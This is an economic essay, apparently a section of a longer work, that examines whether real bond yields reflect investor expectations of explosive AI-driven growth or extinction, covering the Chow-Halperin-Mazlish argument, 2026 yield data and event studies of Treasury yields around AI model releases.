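Extinction risk would matter much more for their results on asset prices. A 1 percent annual risk of extinction would add one percentage point to the safe interest rate, twice the long-run effect of growth from AI. It would also cut the value of a claim on all future consumption from about 50 times this year's consumption to 33. Growth from AI doesn't change that ratio, because they set the elasticity of substitution to 1.

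## Whether low interest rates show that investors expect neither outcome

In their January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used interest rates to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. They reasoned that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected either explosive growth or extinction, but these rates are low. If this is right and bond investors make good use of the information available to them, transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years. Anyone who expects it sooner must think that bond prices are badly wrong, and could make money by betting that rates will rise.

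Chow and colleagues left open whether investors were right. They estimated that if investors were wrong, traders could make at least $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. They were most confident about short horizons, and wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

Real rates were low when they wrote. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent and had been below zero that March. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent. At that yield, a buyer who holds the bond to maturity gets back about 30 percent of the purchasing power they paid.

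The regression results below come from the 2023 draft of their paper. Andrews and Farboodi describe a similar finding in the June 2026 version: across countries, real rates have been higher when people expected faster growth and when faster growth followed.

### Growth forecasts and real interest rates

Most earlier research on this question estimated real interest rates by taking the yields on ordinary bonds and subtracting expected inflation, which was usually estimated from past inflation. This can produce large errors. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7 percent, but professional forecasters expected only 2.7 percent, so this method would have understated the real rate by one percentage point.

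Chow and colleagues instead used yields on inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. For a larger group of countries without such bonds, they took ordinary ten-year yields and subtracted forecasters' ten-year inflation expectations and an estimate of each government's default risk. They then compared these real rates with forecasts of growth over the next ten years from surveys covering 89 countries.

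The table gives their coefficients. The 0.60 in the first row means that when forecasters expected one percentage point more GDP growth, the real rate was 0.60 points higher. R² is the share of the variation in real rates that the growth forecasts explain.

| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP growth | Consumption growth | R² | Ordinary bonds: GDP growth | Consumption growth | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
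| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 21–27% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1% |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2–6% | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1% |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 3–5% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1–2% |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 3–10% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 4–8% |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. This is reasonable support for the first premise, at least for growth. But the argument infers beliefs from rates, and the low R² values are a serious problem for that inference. Growth forecasts never explain more than a tenth of the changes in real rates, so a rise in yields usually has some other cause.

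Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30 percent a year would be a large enough change to outweigh all other influences on interest rates. The coefficient on growth corresponds to γ, and the regressions in changes for inflation-linked bonds give an average of 0.56. At that value, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 16 percentage points to the real rate. That is much less than the 28 points implied by logarithmic utility, but it would still be obvious.

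However, the data contain nothing like such a change. To limit the effect of outliers, Chow and colleagues even dropped cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although they report that the coefficients have the same signs when these cases are included. The 2023 draft also lacks evidence of cause and effect. They planned to use announcements of valuable new patents, which should raise expected growth without directly affecting interest rates, but the section on patents contains only the words "In progress".

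They also compared real rates with the growth that followed. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates were clearly associated with faster growth over the next decade, though the ten-year periods overlap and the four economies tend to rise and fall together. On the fitted line, a real rate of 1.6 percent corresponds to growth of 2.6 percent a year over the next decade, and a rate of −0.2 percent to growth of 0.7 percent. Actual growth is sometimes far from this line. According to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026), the yield on 30-year US inflation-linked bonds peaked at 4.4 percent between 1998 and 2001, yet US growth averaged less than 2 percent a year in the decade after 2000.

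*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes a disagreement among Federal Reserve officials about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor, expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, and has slightly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, think AI will expand the economy's capacity so much that the Fed can keep rates lower. Warsh and Miran's claim is a weak objection to a theory about 30-year bonds because it mostly concerns the next few years of monetary policy. Maresca's model of unequal gains is a stronger objection. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, AI lowers yields slightly at every maturity in the model, even if firms adopt it very quickly.

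### Saving by people who expect to die

Testing whether extinction risk raises interest rates is harder, because nobody has a record of how that risk has changed. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on the question, so they turned to studies of individuals, who should also save less if they expect to die sooner.

Two of the studies come from Malawi. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler compared places and periods with and without a new AIDS treatment that greatly increased life expectancy. Where people could get the treatment, they saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment by Ciancio and colleagues, people who were too pessimistic about their survival invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them how long they could expect to live.

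Huntington's disease, an inherited condition, reduces life expectancy to about 60. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found in US survey data that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, after allowing for income, cognitive ability and attitude to risk.

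The Malawi studies are the most convincing because the change in life expectancy had an outside cause. The Huntington's result concerns education, which pays off only through a person's own career, whereas a bond can go to an heir. A parent who expects to die young may still save for the children. Extinction would remove that reason too, so a risk of extinction should reduce saving by more than an equal risk of individual death. But when only a few people save less, others can lend in their place and the interest rate barely moves. The studies support the mechanism without measuring its effect on interest rates.

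Fear of nuclear war might seem a closer match, since such a war would have threatened everyone at once, but Chow and colleagues have described the evidence in opposite ways. In their post, they wrote that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. In the 2023 draft, they wrote that such people saved more, citing a 1990 survey of 431 Americans by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod and two studies of the US saving rate over the Cold War. They also cited one contrary result, Slemrod's comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, which found lower saving in countries with more fear of war.

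The post is probably right about the survey, because Russett and Slemrod called their article "Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings". The confusion may come from the Doomsday Clock, which some of this research uses to measure danger. The clock shows more minutes to midnight when the world is safer, so a positive correlation between minutes and saving would mean that fear reduces saving.

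Even a clear result from a survey about only the chance of nuclear war would not settle much. Such a war would probably leave survivors, so fear of one can lead people to save either more or less, and the survey would not separate the two effects.

Share prices during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 raise the same difficulty. Finer used intelligence assessments, secret at the time, to identify the US cities that missiles in Cuba could reach, and found that shares in companies headquartered there fell more than others. The location of a headquarters would have made no difference if investors had feared only extinction, so they were worried about the destruction of particular places in a war that other companies would survive. Burdekin and Siklos concluded from daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico that investors saw very little risk of nuclear weapons being used.

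That could mean that investors judged the danger correctly, or that they ignored outcomes in which they would be dead. The crisis also lasted only 13 days, so if it had ended in disaster, a person who sold shares in the middle of it would have had only a few days to spend the money.

### Real yields and AI forecasts at the end of 2026

Real rates are no longer low by recent standards. The US 30-year real rate rose from a low of −0.44 percent in November 2021 (Multpl, *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, 2026) to 3.05 percent by mid-July 2026 (Advisor Perspectives). In August, the US Treasury auctioned 30-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.973 percent. No such auction had produced a yield above 3 percent since October 2001 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The yield was about 2.95 percent in late September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The 10-year real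 yield rose from 2.50 percent at a July auction to 2.95 percent by early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

AI forecasts have changed even more. The Cotra forecasts used in the post gave a roughly 63 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

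Suppose investors shared that view and saw a 50 percent chance that AI will raise growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year at the end of 2028, unless it is misaligned, which has a probability of 15 percent. With logarithmic utility and a time preference of 1 percent, as in the post, the 10-year real yield would be 8.9 percent and the 30-year yield 5.1 percent. If AI raised growth to only 10 percent, the 10-year yield would still be 6.1 percent. Actual yields are far lower.

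The 10-year yield would rise more than the 30-year yield because the same total effect would be spread over fewer years. Investors who expected a transformation within two years would therefore push the 10-year yield above the 30-year yield, but in July 2026 it was about half a percentage point below.

Bond investors could accept the AI Futures Project's forecast and still doubt that it means explosive growth. AI that outperforms experts might be slow to build factories, or run into the bottlenecks described earlier. If such AI had no effect on growth, a 50 percent chance of arrival and a 15 percent chance of misalignment would add only 0.8 percentage points to the 10-year yield, an increase that could easily go unnoticed.

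So the second premise is still true if "low" means lower than very short timelines and explosive growth would imply. It is much less clear that investors give transformative AI no weight, because nobody knows what the real rate would be if they ignored it. The table shows how much the assumed baseline rate matters. The calculation uses the same model as before, with a 30-year yield of 2.95 percent, and attributes everything above the baseline to AI.

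| Assumed 30-year real rate without AI | Implied chance of transformative AI by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 2.8% (the model's own prediction) | 4% |
| 1.6% (the rate at the end of 2022) | 33% |
| −0.44% (the rate in November 2021) | 64% |

If AI explained the entire rise in the 10-year yield since the end of 2022, the implied chance would be lower, at 14 percent. The 30-year yield gives a higher figure because it also reflects events after 2028, so part of its rise could come from AI that investors expect much later.

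AI probably doesn't explain the entire rise in interest rates. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in 10-year yields between February and September 2026 came from real rates rather than higher expected inflation. But Tipswatch linked most of the year's rise in real yields to an inflation shock, which can make investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates high. Christensen and Rudebusch attribute about a fifth of the rise in the long-run real rate since 2020 to news about government deficits and call the rest a puzzle.

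AI can also raise interest rates even if nobody expects a transformation. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, and they compete with other borrowers for the same savings. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) writes that this borrowing is pushing rates up, although a fall in housing investment has offset the effect for now.

### Whether anyone can profit from expecting extinction

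The third premise, that bond investors use information well, normally rests on the profit motive. If a bond is too expensive, an investor who recognizes this can sell it, wait for the price to fall and buy it back for less. Such trades move the price toward its correct level, and investors who are often wrong lose money and influence.

A bet on extinction differs from an ordinary bet because the winner can't collect. An investor who underestimates the danger also never loses money by doing so, since the investor will appear to have been right if humanity survives, and otherwise nobody will be left to compare returns.

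Chow and colleagues answer that people who expect extinction can benefit beforehand by borrowing and spending more. They can, but the benefit is small. Suppose a woman with logarithmic utility would normally consume the same amount this year and ten years from now, and then comes to believe there is a 20 percent chance of extinction in between. If she can borrow against year ten at an interest rate that doesn't reflect this risk, she should consume 11 percent more this year and 11 percent less in year ten. Even if her belief is correct, the gain is worth only about 1 percent of one year's consumption, which would hardly make up for the time she spent studying AI risk.

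Most people also can't borrow at anything like the rate the US government pays. Lenders want collateral or proof of income, and they charge more for unsecured loans. This objection has limits, because people who already save can save less instead of borrowing. Halperin does this himself. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, he said he puts only enough into his retirement account to get his employer's matching contribution.

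Professional investors have a more profitable option. They can borrow long-term bonds and sell them, then buy them back at a lower price if real rates rise. They profit as soon as other investors become worried, so they could spend the money before any extinction. If the yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment rose by two percentage points overnight, the bond would lose 45 percent of its value.

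But other investors may take a long time to become worried. Suppose keeping the position open costs 2 percent of its value each year, because the seller owes more interest on the bonds than the sale proceeds earn. If yields rise by two percentage points after five years, the bond, which then has 25 years left, loses 39 percent of its value, and the seller has paid about 10 percent in costs. If the rise takes 20 years, the bond has only ten years left and loses 18 percent, while the costs have reached about 40 percent. If a catastrophe comes without warning, yields won't rise beforehand and the bet won't pay off.

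Someone who followed the post's suggestion in January 2023 would have made a profit. By September 2026, rising real yields had cut the value of a 30-year bond of this kind by about a quarter. The profit doesn't show that investors had underestimated AI, since anyone who expected rates to rise for another reason would have earned the same.

Some critics object that people plan only for futures in which they survive. A card player who can win only if the next card is a good one plays as if it will be, because no other case is worth planning for. An investor might likewise ignore extinction when deciding how much to save.

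This is mistaken as advice, because savings are useful only if the saver survives, while today's spending is enjoyable whatever happens later. A higher chance of extinction should therefore shift the balance toward spending. But it may well describe how people behave, and there is reason to expect people who ignore extinction to dominate the market. For example, suppose two groups start with equal wealth, have logarithmic utility and earn the same returns. One ignores extinction, and the other believes the yearly hazard is 5 percent and so spends an extra 5 percent of its wealth each year. If humanity survives for 20 years, the worried group will own only 27 percent of the combined wealth, even if the hazard really was 5 percent. Bond prices will then mostly reflect the beliefs of the group that ignored extinction.

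This problem is specific to extinction. If investors underestimate growth, the people who predicted it will still be alive to profit, so the third premise is much more likely to hold for growth than for extinction.

### Why Silicon Valley's expectations are missing from interest rates

Many people who work on AI in San Francisco expect either enormous prosperity or human extinction soon. Halperin, now an economist at the University of Virginia, discussed the gap between their views and bond yields in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March. He said these people are staking tens of billions of dollars and their careers on their beliefs. Investors as a whole don't hold these beliefs with much confidence, and Halperin thinks investors are fairly good at predicting the future.

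Halperin doesn't expect the disagreement to end in a crash. AI could produce something like the boom of the late 1990s, in which AI companies earn a lot and the economy grows faster for a while, though nowhere near 30 percent a year. He also said that growth of 10 percent or more would raise interest rates a great deal, but that an expectation of 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in them. This is a more modest claim than the post's, which covered extinction as well as growth over the next 30 to 50 years.

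As evidence that investors look far ahead, Halperin cited an essay by the research firm Citrini that spread widely in February 2026. It described a hypothetical 2028 economy in which AI had replaced office workers and consumer spending had collapsed. Share prices fell soon afterward, and some people blamed the essay. Halperin found its economics unconvincing, however, because the income from production has to go to somebody. If investors did sell because of a weak argument, the episode shows that they think about the distant future but doesn't show that they assess it well.

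In the podcast interview, Halperin described asset prices as roughly a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs. A small group of very confident investors can therefore have little effect on prices. If investors with 5 percent of all wealth saw a 50 percent chance of explosive growth from the end of 2028, and everybody else saw none, the 10-year real yield would be only about 0.2 percentage points higher. The believers could raise yields further by betting heavily against bonds, but anyone who expects an AI boom can probably earn more by investing in AI companies, so their expectations are more likely to affect share prices and spending on data centers.

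Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, doubted that interest rates would give much warning. He thought investors would not expect 30 percent growth until other economic statistics had already made it obvious. Halperin replied that interest rates depend on expected growth, so they should rise before the growth arrives, whereas wages would change only once the technology was in use. Both could be right if investors are slow to change their minds, because rates would then move only shortly before growth does.

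No market offers a better measure than interest rates. Halperin complained that nobody runs a long-horizon betting market on advanced AI. The closest he knew of was a Kalshi market on whether an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. Metaculus also collects forecasts, but its users don't stake money on them.

Halperin's own forecasts also imply much higher interest rates than bond prices do. He gave a 10 to 15 percent chance of "things getting really crazy" before 2030, and a 50 to 80 percent chance of transformative AI between 2035 and 2050. In the post's model, even the low ends of those ranges imply a 30-year real rate of nearly 6 percent, while the actual rate at the time of the interview was 2.6 percent. He treats interest rates as a check on the most extreme predictions and bases his own view mainly on research about AI. But he said he would be surprised and interested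 if real rates rose by another percentage point. The 10-year rate was then 1.8 percent, and by Lange's figure it has since risen by more than a percentage point.

### What a single yield cannot show

Even if investors were perfectly informed, a real yield is a single number that depends on several beliefs. The extinction hazard (δ) and the growth term (γg) raise it, and uncertainty about growth lowers it. With a time preference of 1 percent, each row of the table gives a 30-year real yield of about 3 percent.

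| γ | Expected growth | Standard deviation of long-run growth | Yearly extinction hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 3.9 points | 1% |

The first and third rows describe an ordinary future. In the second, investors expect slow growth and see a 26 percent chance that humanity will die out within 30 years. In the last, investors expect both of the outcomes that low interest rates supposedly rule out. They see the same chance of extinction and expect AI to more than double the growth rate, but they are so unsure about growth that they put the chance of a 30-year decline at one in ten.

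Surveys of growth forecasts could help, since they measure g directly. With a known γ and an estimate of uncertainty about growth, an economist could subtract the growth terms from the yield. But the remainder would include time preference, ρ, as well as the extinction hazard, and a plausible hazard of 0.1 or 0.2 percent a year is far smaller than the uncertainty about ρ. Changes over time are only slightly more informative, because many other factors also move real rates.

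Share prices don't solve the problem either. Wachter and Wachter infer expected growth from dividend yields, but the result depends on the extra return that investors require on shares. With a real rate of 3 percent and a dividend yield of 1 percent, expected growth is 3 percent if the extra return is 1 percent, and 7 percent if it is 5 percent. That difference of 4 percentage points is larger than the real yield that economists are trying to explain.

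## Bond yields around the release of new AI models

Real yields reflect many beliefs, only some of them about AI. Changes in yields are easier to interpret when they occur just as investors learn something about AI. Other news will arrive in the same weeks, but its effects should roughly cancel out over many such occasions. Andrews and Farboodi used this approach and found that US government bond yields fall around the release of new AI models. This was unexpected because, according to the interest-rate formula used so far, news that makes investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction should raise yields.

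### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi chose four laboratories, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models were most often near the top of a public leaderboard. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025, these labs released major models on 30 different dates. The July 2026 version of the study measures how yields changed from 15 trading days (about three weeks) before each release to 15 trading days after it, then repeats the measurement with 30 days on either side. The windows start early because news about a model often gets out before its release. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

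Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap. The shorter window is 31 days, and sixteen of them add up to 496 days, about twice the number of trading days in a year. For example, Anthropic released a model on August 5, 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, so nobody can tell which release moved yields on August 6. To handle this, Andrews and Farboodi assume that every release has the same effect and that the effects of overlapping releases add up.

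Two tests assess whether chance could explain the results. The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days from the same years and repeats this 5,000 times. If very few of these random sets show a change as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This test assumes that labs don't time their releases in response to each other.

The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. But it needs 199 days of data after the last release it includes, so it covers only the 22 dates before early July 2025.

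A new model can also disappoint, so the study used a Metaculus question to separate good news from bad. The question asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the release dates and later around the other 13.

### How far yields fell

Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. For a 20-year bond that makes a single payment, a fall of 0.1 points raises the price by about 2 percent. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed the same pattern.

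The table gives p-values, the probabilities of finding a change at least as large as the one observed if AI releases had no effect on yields. Andrews and Farboodi looked at twelve combinations of bond type and maturity, so one could easily have a low p-value by chance. They corrected the p-values for this.

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
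| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence from all the releases together is fairly weak. Only one of the four results is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and neither test is significant for the longer window. Using two windows also gives two chances of finding a significant result. A simple correction is to double the smaller p-value in each row, which raises the permutation p-value for all releases to 0.078, above the 5 percent threshold.

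The evidence is stronger for the 17 good-news releases, with p-values of 0.014 in the permutation test and 0.06 in the time-shift test after the same doubling. Yields did not move unusually around the 13 disappointing releases.

In a third test, Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. With the shorter window, the more a release brought the forecast forward, the more yields tended to fall. For 10-year inflation-linked bonds, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.61, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. With the longer window, that correlation drops to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rises to 0.44.

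Andrews and Farboodi checked whether a few unusual weeks could explain the results. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, collapsed on March 10, 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and the first Claude model, and a banking crisis can lower Treasury yields by itself. They repeated the analysis without each release date in turn, and then without every possible pair and trio. Yields still fell around the good-news releases every time, but the fall was not statistically significant when certain pairs or trios were left out.

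They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. In another check, they drew the random dates only from days with events that might move bond prices anyway, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions. The fall in yields around good-news releases remained significant for long maturities in both checks.

The 2025 releases are a partial test on new data, because the first version of the study appeared in July 2025 and relied mainly on releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the good-news releases of 2025, but there were only nine, so the estimate is imprecise.

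### Slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes

Andrews and Farboodi used a model to infer beliefs from the fall in yields. Like the interest-rate formula, the model includes time preference, the extinction hazard, expected growth and uncertainty about growth. They applied it to forward yields, the interest rates that current bond prices imply for a later period. For example, if a 10-year bond yields 2 percent a year and a 20-year bond yields 2.5 percent, the forward yield for the second decade is about 3 percent. They left out the first ten years because AI may take time to affect growth.

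A change in expected growth or in the extinction hazard moves all the later forward yields by the same amount, while a change in uncertainty about growth moves the most distant yields the most. Around the average AI model release, forward yields on inflation-linked bonds fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. The fall was almost the same at every horizon, so changes in uncertainty about growth seem to explain very little of it.

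The formula allows two explanations. It multiplies growth by γ, so with γ = 2, a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth would lower yields by 0.098 points. A fall of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have the same effect, as would a mixture, such as half of each.

"Extreme outcome" covers both extinction and post-scarcity, because a bond payment would be worthless after either. The fall in yields may mean that investors became less afraid of extinction or less hopeful about post-scarcity, but it can't show which.

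Both explanations look implausible when the changes are added up over all 30 releases. One requires expected growth to have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of an expected growth rate of 2 percent. The other requires the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to have fallen by 2.93 points. Since a probability can't go below zero, investors in November 2022 must have put that chance at 2.9 percent a year or more, or about one in four over a decade, unless other news kept raising it between releases. But the 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, so the other terms in the formula would have had to add up to −1.3 percent.

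Andrews and Farboodi accept that the estimates may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible. The least realistic assumption is that people can insure against every risk, which lets them model everybody as one average investor.

### The price ratio of two kinds of Treasury bond

Andrews and Farboodi used this economic model to test whether a lower chance of an extreme outcome could by itself explain the changes in bond yields. They compared the price of an ordinary Treasury bond with the price of an inflation-linked Treasury bond that pays on the same date.

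A lower chance of extinction would raise the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged, as with the government and company bonds described earlier. Lower expected inflation would raise only the ordinary bond's price. Suppose a 20-year ordinary bond yields 4.5 percent and a 20-year inflation-linked bond yields 2.5 percent. They cost 0.415 and 0.610 per unit of payment, a ratio of 0.68. If expected inflation falls by 0.1 percentage points, the ratio rises to 0.69.

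The price of ordinary bonds relative to inflation-linked ones rose around the releases. The increase was marginally significant for maturities of nine years or more and became clearer as maturity increased. A change in the probability of extinction or post-scarcity therefore can't be the whole explanation. Investors probably also came to expect lower inflation in the long run.

This rules out only the idea that nothing changed except the perceived risk of extinction. If a release made investors expect both less inflation and less danger of extinction, the ratio would rise because of inflation, but the fall in real yields could still come entirely from extinction risk.

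### Who gains from AI

Yields can fall while expected economic growth rises if the people who buy safe bonds won't share in the growth. In Maresca's 2026 model of unequal gains, AI shifts wealth toward people who invest in risky assets, and the households that determine the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Yields then depend on how fast these households expect their own consumption to grow. If a new AI model lowers that growth rate by 0.05 percentage points, yields fall by 0.1 points when γ is 2, even if everybody expects the economy as a whole to grow faster.

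The direction of the change in yields fits the model, but its size is hard to reconcile with it. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, AI has only a "muted" effect on yields in the model, whereas thirty releases that each lowered long-term yields by 0.1 percentage points would lower them by 3 percentage points in total.

Share prices don't help much either. If good news about AI moves wealth to shareholders, share prices should presumably rise around releases that bring good news. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual in the S&P 500 or the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. However, Maresca's model also predicts that investors will require a much higher return on shares, which would hold share prices down.

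A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) described a mechanism that raises interest rates. In the model, AI takes over people's work, and each household's share of the AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to own as much capital as they can beforehand. They accept a low return on capital because it also brings a claim on AI labor. Bonds bring no such claim, so they have to pay much more to attract buyers. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition.

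Both models are about inequality, but in the 2025 model a bond is a poor substitute for owning capital, while in the 2026 model people who expect to lose out hold bonds for protection. If the competition for wealth were already strong, yields should have risen around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward. They fell, so either investors weren't thinking about this competition or something else outweighed its effect.

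Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds a different theory on the fact that rich people save a larger part of their income. As AI takes over work, income moves from workers to the owners of capital. They save much of it, and the extra saving lowers the interest rate in the long run. In the model, the long-run rate is

ρ / (1 + θW),

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4 percent and θW is 1, the interest rate is 2 percent. If the owners' wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 1.3 percent. Nobody needs to become poorer for this to happen. Wages rise in Caballero's richer economy too, although workers receive a smaller share of total income.

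Caballero considers the fall in yields around AI releases consistent with this long-run effect. But the model also includes a transition in which companies invest heavily and interest rates rise, and Caballero writes that the economy may already be in it. If so, good news about AI should raise short-term real yields and lower only long-term ones. Andrews and Farboodi found that real yields fell at every maturity around good-news releases, and most at the short end. This counts against the theory as an explanation of these falls in yields, though it may still be right about the long run.

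In the May 2026 version of the theory, Caballero described AI booms as rational but fragile, lasting only while investors' beliefs stayed coordinated. In the July version, rational investors would never start a boom. It starts only if investors are too optimistic for a while, and it leaves a lasting benefit only if companies install enough equipment before investors realize their mistake.

### Whether AI makes government debt safer

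So far, every explanation has treated US government bonds as safe. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI makes them safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, so the government could repay its debts more easily and investors would accept a lower yield.

The effect could be large, because small differences in growth compound into large differences in future tax revenue. The benefit also depends on the tax code, since a government that relies mainly on taxing wages would gain less from AI that shifted income from workers to owners of capital.

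Andrews and Farboodi have more evidence on this explanation than on the others, and most of it is unfavorable. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, so the price of a swap on US government debt measures how likely investors think a default is. If AI news made the debt safer, this price should fall around good-news releases. Five-year bond yields fell, but the price of five-year swaps showed no unusual movement except for some early in the window.

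Corporate bonds provide a second check on whether the government's risk changed. If good news about AI made only the government safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should widen. Instead, yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell and the gap narrowed slightly, while around the disappointing releases it widened. But AI news can also change how safe companies look, particularly those that have borrowed to invest in AI, and this could hide a change in the government's risk.

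The idea is more plausible if investors worry about inflation instead of default. A government with too much debt may let inflation reduce the debt's real value, and default swaps don't pay out when that happens. Better public finances would then lower the yields on ordinary bonds more than those on inflation-linked bonds, which fits the rise in the price ratio. But better public finances would not explain why inflation-linked yields also fell.

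Long-term yields can also fall because investors accept a smaller term premium, the extra yield they want for tying up their money for many years. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, a note from the investment firm PIMCO, suggests that AI may lower this premium by increasing demand for safe assets. If that explains part of the fall in yields, the loss of expected growth may be smaller than 0.049 points per release. The extra demand might come from people who fear losing out to AI. In Chen's model, these people buy AI shares as insurance.

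Investment works in the opposite direction. Good news about AI should encourage companies to borrow and build, which pushes interest rates up. Through investment, the news could lower rates only if companies delayed spending, for example by putting off chip purchases this year because they expect much better chips next year.

### Why disappointing releases don't raise yields

If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, whichever of these explanations is right. But yields didn't rise around the 13 releases that moved the forecast later.

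Andrews and Farboodi suggest that most of these releases weren't bad news. They looked at a second Metaculus question, which asks whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The probability rose by 1.3 percentage points on average around the 17 good-news releases, but it also rose by 0.5 points around the 13 supposedly disappointing ones. Forecasters may have become more confident that powerful AI was coming, even if they thought it would take longer to build a single system that combined robotic skills with all the other required abilities.

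The explanation is reasonable, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from 2022 and 2023. By autumn 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95 percent, so later releases could hardly raise it. For nine of the 13 disappointing releases, the forecast didn't change at all.

It also makes the long run of good surprises harder to explain. If investors use information well, good and bad surprises should be about equally common, because investors will already have allowed for any improvement they can predict. A long run of good surprises is possible, since AI did improve faster than many people expected, but after the first ten or fifteen releases investors should have started to expect the next one to be good too. In one of the world's busiest markets, someone who bought 20-year bonds three weeks before every release would have earned a return roughly 2 percentage points higher each time than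 by buying at other times.

### Open-weight models

The four labs in the study keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, modify and run it. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 24 closed releases and 23 open-weight ones, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

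Fifteen trading days after a closed release, yields on 30-year Treasury bonds were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below trend. After an open-weight release, they were 0.11 to 0.15 points above it. Yields on inflation-linked bonds moved in the same directions by about 0.07 to 0.10 points. Across all 47 releases combined, the effect on yields was close to zero.

The rise after open-weight releases is the less certain part of this result. Its p-values are between 0.04 and 0.08, and in some checks Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from the trend. There is stronger evidence for the difference between the two groups, with p-values below 0.01 in the main analysis, but it also becomes statistically insignificant when some releases are left out.

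In the simple model, these results would mean that closed releases make investors expect slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes, and that open releases do the reverse. Open models might speed up growth by spreading the benefits of AI faster, since companies can use them at much lower prices. They might also make extreme outcomes more likely, since people can remove their safeguards, which some researchers consider a serious danger to humanity. A bond investor who believed either argument would want a higher yield, so we can't tell from the rise which one investors had in mind.

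The result fits the theories about who gains from AI better than the theory about government debt. The profits from a closed model go to one company's owners, while the gains from an open model spread more widely, including to bondholders. Under the government debt theory, an open model that raised growth would also raise tax revenue, which should make the debt safer and lower yields. Björkegren suggests another possibility, that open models increase the demand for loans by allowing many more companies to invest in their own AI.

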